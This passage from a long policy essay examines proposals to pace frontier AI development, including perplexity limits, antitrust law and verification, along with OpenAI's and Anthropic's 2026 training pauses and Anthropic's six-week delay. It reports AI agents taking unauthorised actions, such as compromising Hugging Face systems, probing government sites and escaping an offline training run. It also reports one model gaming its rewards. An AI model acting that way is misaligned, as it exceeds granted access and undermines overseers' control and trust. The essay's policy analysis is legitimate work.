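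Schulman also said he signed because it helped to establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. This is useful if the companies are cautious, since each may be willing to slow down but unaware that the others are. A public list of signatories that includes senior people from competing laboratories makes that less likely, but it doesn't help detect cheating.

### A shared limit on capability

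In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tying the condition to what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by their perplexity, and published OpenAI's own scores as a first step.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen in training. Suppose a text has N tokens. For each one, the model reads what comes before and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Call the probability it gave to the token that actually came next p₁ for the first token, p₂ for the second, and so on. Then

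log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gives the right tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8. On average it was as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of one. Researchers also call the logarithm the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it at that stage.

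Cornelißen explained in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) that OpenAI's test text is a collection of its own internal source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity falls only from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.0 in that range.

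Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, tools that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers (passage reproduced on LessWrong in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He didn't say where the first limit should be.

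Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to have developers show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has proposed a commitment but not yet made one, since it hasn't promised to stop at any particular score if the others don't agree.

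A limit on perplexity avoids the main problem with Altman's 2023 statement, because renaming a model doesn't change its perplexity. A developer can also measure the loss repeatedly during a training run, so a verifier with access could see the model approaching the limit. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity also accounts for better algorithms, which let a company reach the same level with fewer chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

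Comparing companies is harder because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one company's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250. The first model has a log-perplexity of 1.00 and the second 0.80, a much bigger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidmanheim warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that ignored this would stop Anthropic first. People at OpenAI replied that the adjustment was easy and that they hadn't proposed a specific rule. They are right about the arithmetic, since one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead.

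Companies would also need a common test. Other developers can't run OpenAI's test on their models unless OpenAI gives them its source code, and they could then train on that code. A verifier could keep a test text secret and run it on every company's models, but it would need access to them.

The greater weakness is that pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining, and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. If the industry had agreed in 2023 not to go beyond GPT-4's pretraining loss, OpenAI could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.

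*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), from researchers at Google DeepMind, proves that if a model from a wide class of language models is highly confident and correct on a long enough input, there must be another input where it is wrong but its log-perplexity is close to zero. Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so one wrong token in a very long text barely changes it, even if the whole answer depends on that token. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore differ in whether they get a task right.

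Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly harming the abilities it cared about. Davidmanheim agreed that it would be simple to deliberately sabotage a model's performance on a known text, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most other measures. Stein-Perlman preferred limits on compute, partly because a company held at a capability limit can keep improving its algorithms and could then advance quickly once the limit ended.

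Anthropic answered within two weeks. On 4 December, its chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but wrote that it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Publishing the curves put both companies at some disadvantage, since rivals can read them too, as Pachocki acknowledged. The curves are better evidence of interest in a shared limit than another essay would have been, though each company measured its own models.

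### Whether competitors may agree to pause

American competition law may forbid the most effective kind of agreement, a coordinated pause by rival companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to restrict output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they won't hear a justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observed that a coordinated pause would look like an agreement to restrict output, since the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products.

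Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the association couldn't ask a court to make an exception for its industry.

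The engineers were protecting their fees as well as the public, and their ban on bidding had no obvious end. A pause that begins when a model fails a dangerous-capability test and ends when the developer has fixed the problem is narrower. The possible harm is also catastrophic, and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. Felstead thought a court might view such an arrangement more charitably. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and losing could mean paying triple damages. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

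The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Felstead examined versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. It is highest if the companies make a formal pact. It falls in between if each company contracts separately with the same auditor, because one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

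This conflicts with the payoff example. Companies stop gaining from cheating when the chance of detection times the penalty is large enough, so a good pact needs close monitoring and serious consequences. Felstead pointed out that verification and penalties would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Small differences in wording could matter. Pachocki wrote of an industry standard that developers are committed to, while Kaplan described the same proposal as one that laboratories could adopt individually. Individual adoption is probably safer legally but a weaker constraint.

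A statute would remove most of the difficulty, because companies that stop training when the law requires it aren't conspiring. Felstead thought this was the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. In the meantime, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by issuing new guidance on when a safety pause would be judged under the rule of reason. He didn't want a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

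### The objection that the conditions are never met

These promises may be sincere and still never lead to a pause. Anthropic would pause if others verifiably did, but nobody has built the systems to verify it. The Council on Foreign Relations, under the heading "Why the AI race can't slow down", called Anthropic's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". If every company waits for the others, each can keep training indefinitely without breaking its promise, and still take credit for being willing to stop. The open letter of 2023 is a discouraging precedent, which Felstead says "changed nothing" because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

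Unconditional pledges haven't proved more dependable than conditional ones. Anthropic's 2023 policy didn't depend on other companies acting, and the company withdrew it before it required much sacrifice, citing competitors' behaviour as a reason. A promise that already allows for competitors may last longer. Companies also have some control over whether the conditions are met. They can pay for research on verification, give outsiders access and publish data that rivals can compare, without slowing down first.

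Events in 2026 also suggest that the example's prediction that nobody slows down alone is too strong. OpenAI says it paused some training in September "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both were short, and a company may be able to pause alone for six weeks but not for a year. Short delays could still be a start, since two companies could use a few weeks to test ways of checking on each other, when neither would lose much if the other cheated.

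The objection is strongest against conditions with no deadline and no test. A condition such as "if others verifiably did so" can remain unmet forever without anyone being at fault. A company that wanted its promise to bind could say which rivals must join, what evidence it would accept from them, and when it expects verification to be possible. In its June essay, Anthropic promised conversations with governments and other companies "in the coming months", but it set no date for a working system and didn't say what evidence from a rival would be enough.

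## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in the second half of 2026 without waiting for rivals to join them. The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. In the best-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, models it was testing compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

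Sources count OpenAI's pauses differently. Fortune (2026) described the August pause as the first time the company had held back development for safety reasons. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted the September halt as the second in three months and dated the first to July. Both counts are defensible, because OpenAI stopped some research straight after the Hugging Face incident, announced a wider slowdown in August and halted again in September. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to compare three pauses: OpenAI's in August, Anthropic's at about the same time, and OpenAI's in September.

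### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI gave the first public notice of a pause on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on severe risks. OpenAI said it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

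A fuller account followed on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company gave the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing down, and reported three separate stoppages:

- It had stopped RL training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks.
- It was still holding back its largest planned frontier RL run.
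- It was still holding back a significant number of Astra workloads.

OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. The Astra workloads could resume once engineers had moved them to systems that met the new security standard. For the large run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and evaluations, but didn't say how much would be enough.

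The smaller runs therefore continued by design, as did the Astra work that already met the new requirements. The announcement did not restrict pretraining. A Shepparton News story that OpenAI had paused training on Astra was too broad.

OpenAI did not give a start date for its two-week pause and, according to the same story, did not reply when asked. Reports differed on whether the pause was over. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described it in the past tense, as OpenAI's own post did, but a later Axios article said the company had "committed to" a two-week pause. If the past tense is right, the pause began no later than 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

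That affects whether OpenAI was keeping an earlier promise. Fortune reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. If that commitment caused the pause, it would be a rare case of a conditional commitment stopping work, which Anthropic's old pledge apparently never did. But the RL pause seems to have started before the condition was met. The 7 August pause on Astra activities fits the framework much better. By 18 August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the same condition may not apply to its next model.

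No outsider publicly confirmed that any training had stopped. The closest thing to outside confirmation came from a White House official, who told reporters that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Anthropic's paused environments

Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had "paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". It had also paused outside cyber evaluations of those models and, briefly, its internal ones.

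An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rule for scoring the results. A single run can use many environments, so a company can withdraw the riskier ones and keep training the same model on the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks", which suggests that training of those models stopped altogether. But Anthropic's own wording covers only part of RL, lets the company decide what counts as "higher-risk", and does not mention pretraining.

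Anthropic resumed most of the RL after building a classifier that automatically detects and blocks a model's attempts to get out of its test environment. Some high-risk environments were still on hold at the end of August, either because staff had yet to review them by hand or because they needed a newer version of the classifier. These conditions are more concrete than OpenAI's wish for more evidence of alignment, although Anthropic alone decided when it had met them.

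On 14 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, the press contrasted this with OpenAI's slowdown. Yet Anthropic was probably holding back some training at the time, because it presented its August measures as changes from "the past month", and a pause of three weeks or more within August must have included the 14th.

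The two statements don't strictly conflict, because one concerned whether advancing capabilities required the company to pause its top models and the other described a temporary withdrawal of certain training tasks. Still, anyone reading the news on 14 August would have concluded that Anthropic saw no reason to stop any training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the correction more than two weeks later.

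Anthropic also described slowdowns from earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model had learned to game its rewards, and restarted from a saved copy. In April it froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems and put them back only after repairs. The April freeze lasted longer than OpenAI's August pause and may have affected training quality more. But the freeze applied to changes to the environments, and Anthropic did not say it had stopped training, so whether it counts as a pause depends on the definition.

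No outside party confirmed any of this. Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR, the evaluation organisation, but the subject was the incidents.

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during a training run that should have kept it offline. OpenAI stopped that run and then halted "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a model rather than training it.

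This was the broadest of the three pauses, but its exact scope is unclear. If "with tool-use" applied only to inference, all training of the top models stopped. If it also applied to training and evaluation, pretraining could have continued, since it ordinarily involves no tools. When OpenAI later announced that work had resumed, it mentioned RL training and internal use of its frontier models, which fits the second reading slightly better. OpenAI also didn't list its "most capable models", so it could continue training any model it didn't count among them.

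The conditions for resuming were clearer than in August. OpenAI said it would first confirm that it had closed the security gap and then red-team the system further. It said it would not resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. Condon said the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days. But the company stopped the first run before the wider halt, and Condon reported that it decided on the wider halt hours after a separate OpenAI disclosure on Friday 25 September. If so, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days.

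Press coverage added to the confusion. Condon's article linked the pause to OpenAI agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) correctly traced it to a separate incident on 20 September. A Reuters story that KSL published as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dated that incident to 2 September, probably by dropping the zero. Readers relying on that date would think the pause could have lasted a month. Again, no outsider confirmed when the training stopped or restarted.

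### When the public found out

| What stopped | Began | Ended | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models for deployment | No date given; by 4 August if over by 18 August | Apparently by 18 August | 18 August |
| OpenAI: largest planned frontier RL run | No date given | No end announced | 18 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | No date given; probably by 10 August | Mostly by 31 August | 31 August |
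| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September for one run; the rest possibly about 25 September | 1 October | Start: about 25 September; end: 23 October |

Only the September pause became public while all of the affected work was still on hold. In the other two, the main stoppage was over or nearly over by the time outsiders could have asked to check it, so a checker would have had to rely on the company's records. Those records would need to be detailed, because a developer that withdraws some RL environments can keep the same chips busy with the remaining ones, or use them to serve customers or pretrain another model. Measuring only how heavily the data centre was being used might not have revealed any of these pauses.

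OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. For those 22 days, the latest public information was that it would resume only when it had better safeguards. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, several times the EU's threshold of 10^25. A rival that had chosen to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have given up that much training before learning that OpenAI had resumed.

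The delays also make it hard for companies to respond to each other's restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been holding back RL training in early August, which is roughly what each has said it would like to see across the industry. But neither had announced it, so unless they were in private contact, each would have had to assume that the other was training at full speed.

A company that has just found a security flaw has to avoid revealing it before fixing it, and announcing a pause in training may prompt questions about the cause. This could justify waiting a few days to announce the pause, but it is a poor reason to wait three weeks to announce that training has resumed, because by then the company believes it has fixed the problem.

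### The outside reviews

Several outside organisations examined the incidents, but their findings concern why models misbehaved. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked METR to review the incidents. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also worked on OpenAI's case and concluded that the agents had been pursuing a high score on their task, not a longer-term scheme. Neither company has said that it asked METR or Redwood to verify the pauses by establishing which training runs stopped, or for how long.

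Outsiders could check the incidents much more easily than the pauses because the effects of the incidents reached their own computers, whereas a paused training run leaves nothing comparable there. The UK AI Security Institute discovered one incident during its own test. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported an attempt against a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed. The department could then examine its own systems, and it reported no evidence of any impact.

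On 22 October, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to a Reuters story published by KSL. OpenAI had ended its September pause and restarted training three weeks earlier, though it didn't announce this until 23 October. This shows why outside testing would be useful before a restart, when the findings could still affect the decision. It doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own condition for resuming, which was to close one particular gap and do more testing.

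### OpenAI's guidelines for continuing a run

On 28 September, with its top models still on hold, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured documentation of a frontier RL run's safety before the run continues. At best, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into settled practice.

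The documentation would cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone who didn't write the documentation would then look for flaws in its argument and write a "dissent report", which the training team would have to answer. The case would next go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, any one of whom could veto the run.

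Under the guidelines, a run would also stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, and the company would have a plan for halting all related training if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the safety case. OpenAI already had a similar rule in August, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was a false alarm. The dissent report and the veto, which the August post did not mention, would add checks before a run goes ahead.

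The record-keeping may be the most useful part for outsiders. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of agents' interactions during RL training, evaluation and internal use. An auditor with the complete records could look for the gap that a pause should leave and see when activity resumed. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check the safety case, and for internal bodies such as the company's Safety and Security Committee to see it. But the records would not cover pretraining, and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. The company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident, but it did not commit to announcing when it stops or restarts a run.

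OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect three days before it resumed training. By 18 November it described safety cases as part of how it manages frontier training. Outsiders still can't tell whether the runs restarted on 1 October had completed safety cases.

### The large run held since August

OpenAI has not publicly said whether it has started the "largest planned frontier RL run" that it was holding back on 18 August. The October announcement covered RL training of frontier models in general and did not single out that run. The run may have begun between the two pauses or after 1 October, or OpenAI may still be holding it back or have dropped it.

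OpenAI's description of the run makes the question hard to answer even in principle. The company gave no name, size or planned start date, and identified the run only as the largest in its plans. If OpenAI split it into two smaller runs, or planned a bigger one for next year, the original description would no longer identify a specific run. Altman's 2023 statement about GPT-5 had a similar weakness.

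OpenAI could have trained a new product in the smaller runs that continued throughout, so its release wouldn't be conclusive. A sudden jump in ability would be some evidence, but better methods or a stronger pretrained model could also produce one. Short of a leak or an announcement, an outsider would need to compare OpenAI's August plan with its later records of RL jobs. If OpenAI had disclosed in August roughly how much compute the run would use, even to an auditor in confidence, the auditor could now look for a job of that size.

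### Restraint and its critics

The pauses are still evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for monitored inference. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in April. The companies reported these costs themselves, but employees could contradict such details, and both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

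Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a good sign. She argued that pacing means giving a laboratory enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, which need not be a fixed period. On this view, it matters less that OpenAI never gave exact dates, provided it used the time well. An AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement, but wanted companies to act next time before they lost control of anything.

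Gizmodo accused both companies of "paying lip service" to global guardrails while continuing their own development. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate but believed that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment internally. If he is right about the researchers, the August pause may have hurt OpenAI less than carrying on would have, and is weak evidence of what the company would do if pausing would seriously harm it.

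Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the August pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that ad hoc decisions to slow down were not enough and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to spend the extra time on serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

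Toner and Adler are partly answering different questions. A pause of uncertain length can make a particular model safer even if competitors can't confirm it. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down too, or a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary action, needs to know what will trigger a pause and whether it is happening. OpenAI's September guidelines would make its pauses more predictable but would do much less to let others verify them. Other developers have no obligation to follow the guidelines.

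When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general obtained commitments about how the company makes safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover how OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly it resumed training and evaluating the same models. If this is correct, the attorneys general can already question OpenAI's decision to restart a run, although they would still need the company's records to know when the run had stopped.

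## Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training in August and September after something went wrong. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 applies to a run Anthropic had not yet started, and he wrote that it "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Most of the six weeks probably still lay ahead when he announced it, so an outsider with the right access could check the delay as it happens.

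### The wording and the dates

In the paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". He gave no exact dates. If the delay is exactly 42 days, Anthropic must have planned to start between 20 and 30 November and must now plan to start between 1 and 11 January. In that case, no more than ten days of the delay had passed when the essay appeared. "At least" also allows for an earlier planned start and a longer delay, such as 61 days for a run moved from 1 November to 1 January.

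Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Security is a good reason to delay pretraining in particular, because a company saves copies of the weights throughout the run and they become more valuable to a thief as training goes on. Alignment is a less obvious reason, since much of the work on a model's behaviour comes after pretraining, though the choice of pretraining data also matters.

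*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from that number how close the company is to meeting the security standard it set itself, because it has not defined the standard.

### What Anthropic can still do before January

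Constantin reported that Anthropic is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic may therefore already have trained models that the public hasn't seen, which makes it harder to tell which model Amodei meant by "our next model".

Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was about to use its computing time for post-training anyway. A gap between pretraining runs would be normal. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic had planned to start in November and the gap is now longer than planned, but the company hasn't published its earlier schedule.

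Because the delay covers only pretraining, Anthropic could keep preparing data and running small experiments, and could do more midtraining and RL on its existing models. Amodei didn't say whether Anthropic had stopped any of this, or how large a test run could be before it counted as the start of pretraining.

Anthropic's staff changes may slow some of the work that the delay doesn't cover. *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay (Parekh, 2026), reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from the RL, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now moving, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. The teams losing staff could still be short of people long after January.

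Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, ABC News reported. The coverage of the essay doesn't mention a promise to announce when the run starts. OpenAI took 22 days to tell the public that it had resumed training in October. If Anthropic began pretraining in early January without announcing it, people could believe for weeks that the delay was still in force. Parekh also notes that Amodei called the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, which leaves Anthropic free to change them.

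No outsider has publicly confirmed the delay, and none of the reports on the essay mentions Anthropic asking anyone to. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who might well notice if a large run began, but it hasn't announced that checking this is part of their job. It also hasn't disclosed the run's planned start date or size, or what its training chips are doing in the meantime.

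Other commenters thought Anthropic was unlikely to cheat. Jacob Young expected someone to blow the whistle if the company used such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. Afterimage argued that by faking the pause, Anthropic would lose the trust it had earned for very little gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. Both arguments are fairly convincing for a secret full-size run, which many employees would have to know about. They are weaker for a large "test run" or a long period of midtraining, because staff who considered that consistent with Amodei's words would have nothing to report. Afterimage's argument also implies that a company that keeps a six-week promise might still break another if it had more to gain from cheating.

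### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, about 23% of a six-month lead and about 12% of a twelve-month lead. Anthropic will lose that much ground only if its rivals do not slow down. RogerDearnaley, another commenter, thought that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount in the autumn. His estimate is probably too high, since OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to about 25 days and covered only part of its training. However, nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it held back its largest RL run.

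The delay can also be measured in compute. The illustrative cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so in 42 days it performs

42 × 3.456 × 10^24 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 15 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and nearly 70 times the computation used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. But a company gives up that much computation only if its chips sit idle. If it uses them to run experiments or serve customers, it loses only time on the delayed model.

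It may not lose the full six weeks either, because a later start can allow a better run. Suppose the run would have taken T days, and that during a delay of D days the company finds improvements that make it s times faster. The model is then finished later by

D − T(1 − 1/s) days.

How much time the company recovers depends on how quickly its methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, s over 42 days is 3^(42/365), or about 1.13. A company improving at twice that rate would cut the compute to a ninth each year, and s would be about 1.29. The table shows how much later the model would be finished after a 42-day delay.

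| Compute needed after a year | Run planned for 90 days | Run planned for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 31 days later | 21 days later |
| One ninth | 22 days later | 2 days later |

These rates are invented, but the doubling is relevant because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News. In the bottom right-hand case, almost all of the delay disappears. Getting more chips during the six weeks would have the same effect.

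The table probably overstates how much time a company would recover, since it could have added some of the improvements to a run already under way. For example, the K2-Horizon team changed its data mix between phases. Only changes that need a fresh start, such as a new model design, really benefit from waiting. A company that wanted to set itself back the full six weeks could freeze the run's design at the original start date. This would also prevent a software overhang, a stock of better methods that speeds up progress once a pause ends. Amodei's paragraph doesn't include such a freeze, which would partly defeat the delay's safety purpose because Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment.

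### The 14-day wait and the proposed speed limit

Amodei also promised that, for the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him calling the wait an experiment and a "first small step". According to Parekh, safety and security staff can use the model immediately. Constantin reported that the wait may grow longer, and that the promise came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

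The delay is a small version of a rule that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. He described recursive self-improvement as a range, from routine jobs that companies have given models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors with no human involvement. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To separate the two, he proposed that a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" should not help improve future frontier models until a waiting period has passed. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

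Lotz (2026) reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. A state might then be able to require a longer wait. Parekh adds that the proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a digest of press coverage, David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, said that a draft bill from Anthropic sets a lower threshold for frontier models than the essay implies.

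A fixed wait has more effect the faster each generation of models is developed. If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds at most 8% to that time and a 90-day wait at most 50%. If AI shortens development to 30 days, the same waits add at most 47% and 300%. If each model depends on help from the previous one, a company can produce at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however fast its research becomes. Anthropic's own wait would therefore barely restrain the company until self-improvement was extremely fast, whereas the legal version would start to matter much earlier.

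These figures are upper limits, because work doesn't stop during the wait. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be nearly as useful. They would probably spend part of the first two weeks testing the new one even without the wait.

### Why the wait is harder to check than the delay

Compute accounting can rule out a large pretraining run, but asking a finished model for research help takes very little compute. Take a model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token, and assume the usual rule of thumb of two operations per weight. If 1,000 researchers each have it process a million tokens in a day, the total is

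1,000 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The illustrative cluster could do that in five seconds, or in less than ten minutes if the researchers used a hundred times as many tokens. Compute accounts could never be precise enough to detect so little compute, especially at a company that runs the same model for safety research and testing all day.

A verifier would have to know why people were using the model. An engineer who asks it to repair an RL environment might be trying to stop a model from cheating, to make it more capable, or both. Routine coding is also hard to classify, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and some of that code presumably supports training new models. Amodei's promise covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, and it is unclear from the published wording whether ordinary engineering counts.

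Outsiders would also struggle to know when the 14 days had begun, because the end of training, like its start, depends on how it is defined. Researchers could get help from an earlier saved copy of the model before the 14 days began, or from a smaller model trained on the new one's answers. Because Anthropic has paused releases, the whole waiting period could pass before anyone outside the company knew the model existed.

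Anthropic could make the rule easier to check by denying its capabilities teams access to the new model for 14 days. An auditor could then examine permissions and usage logs for the model without having to judge the purpose of every request. Safety researchers would still have access, so the auditor would also need to sample their work. Parekh says Anthropic keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, which might help, but the company hasn't explained how it will enforce the wait.

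### How investors and critics responded

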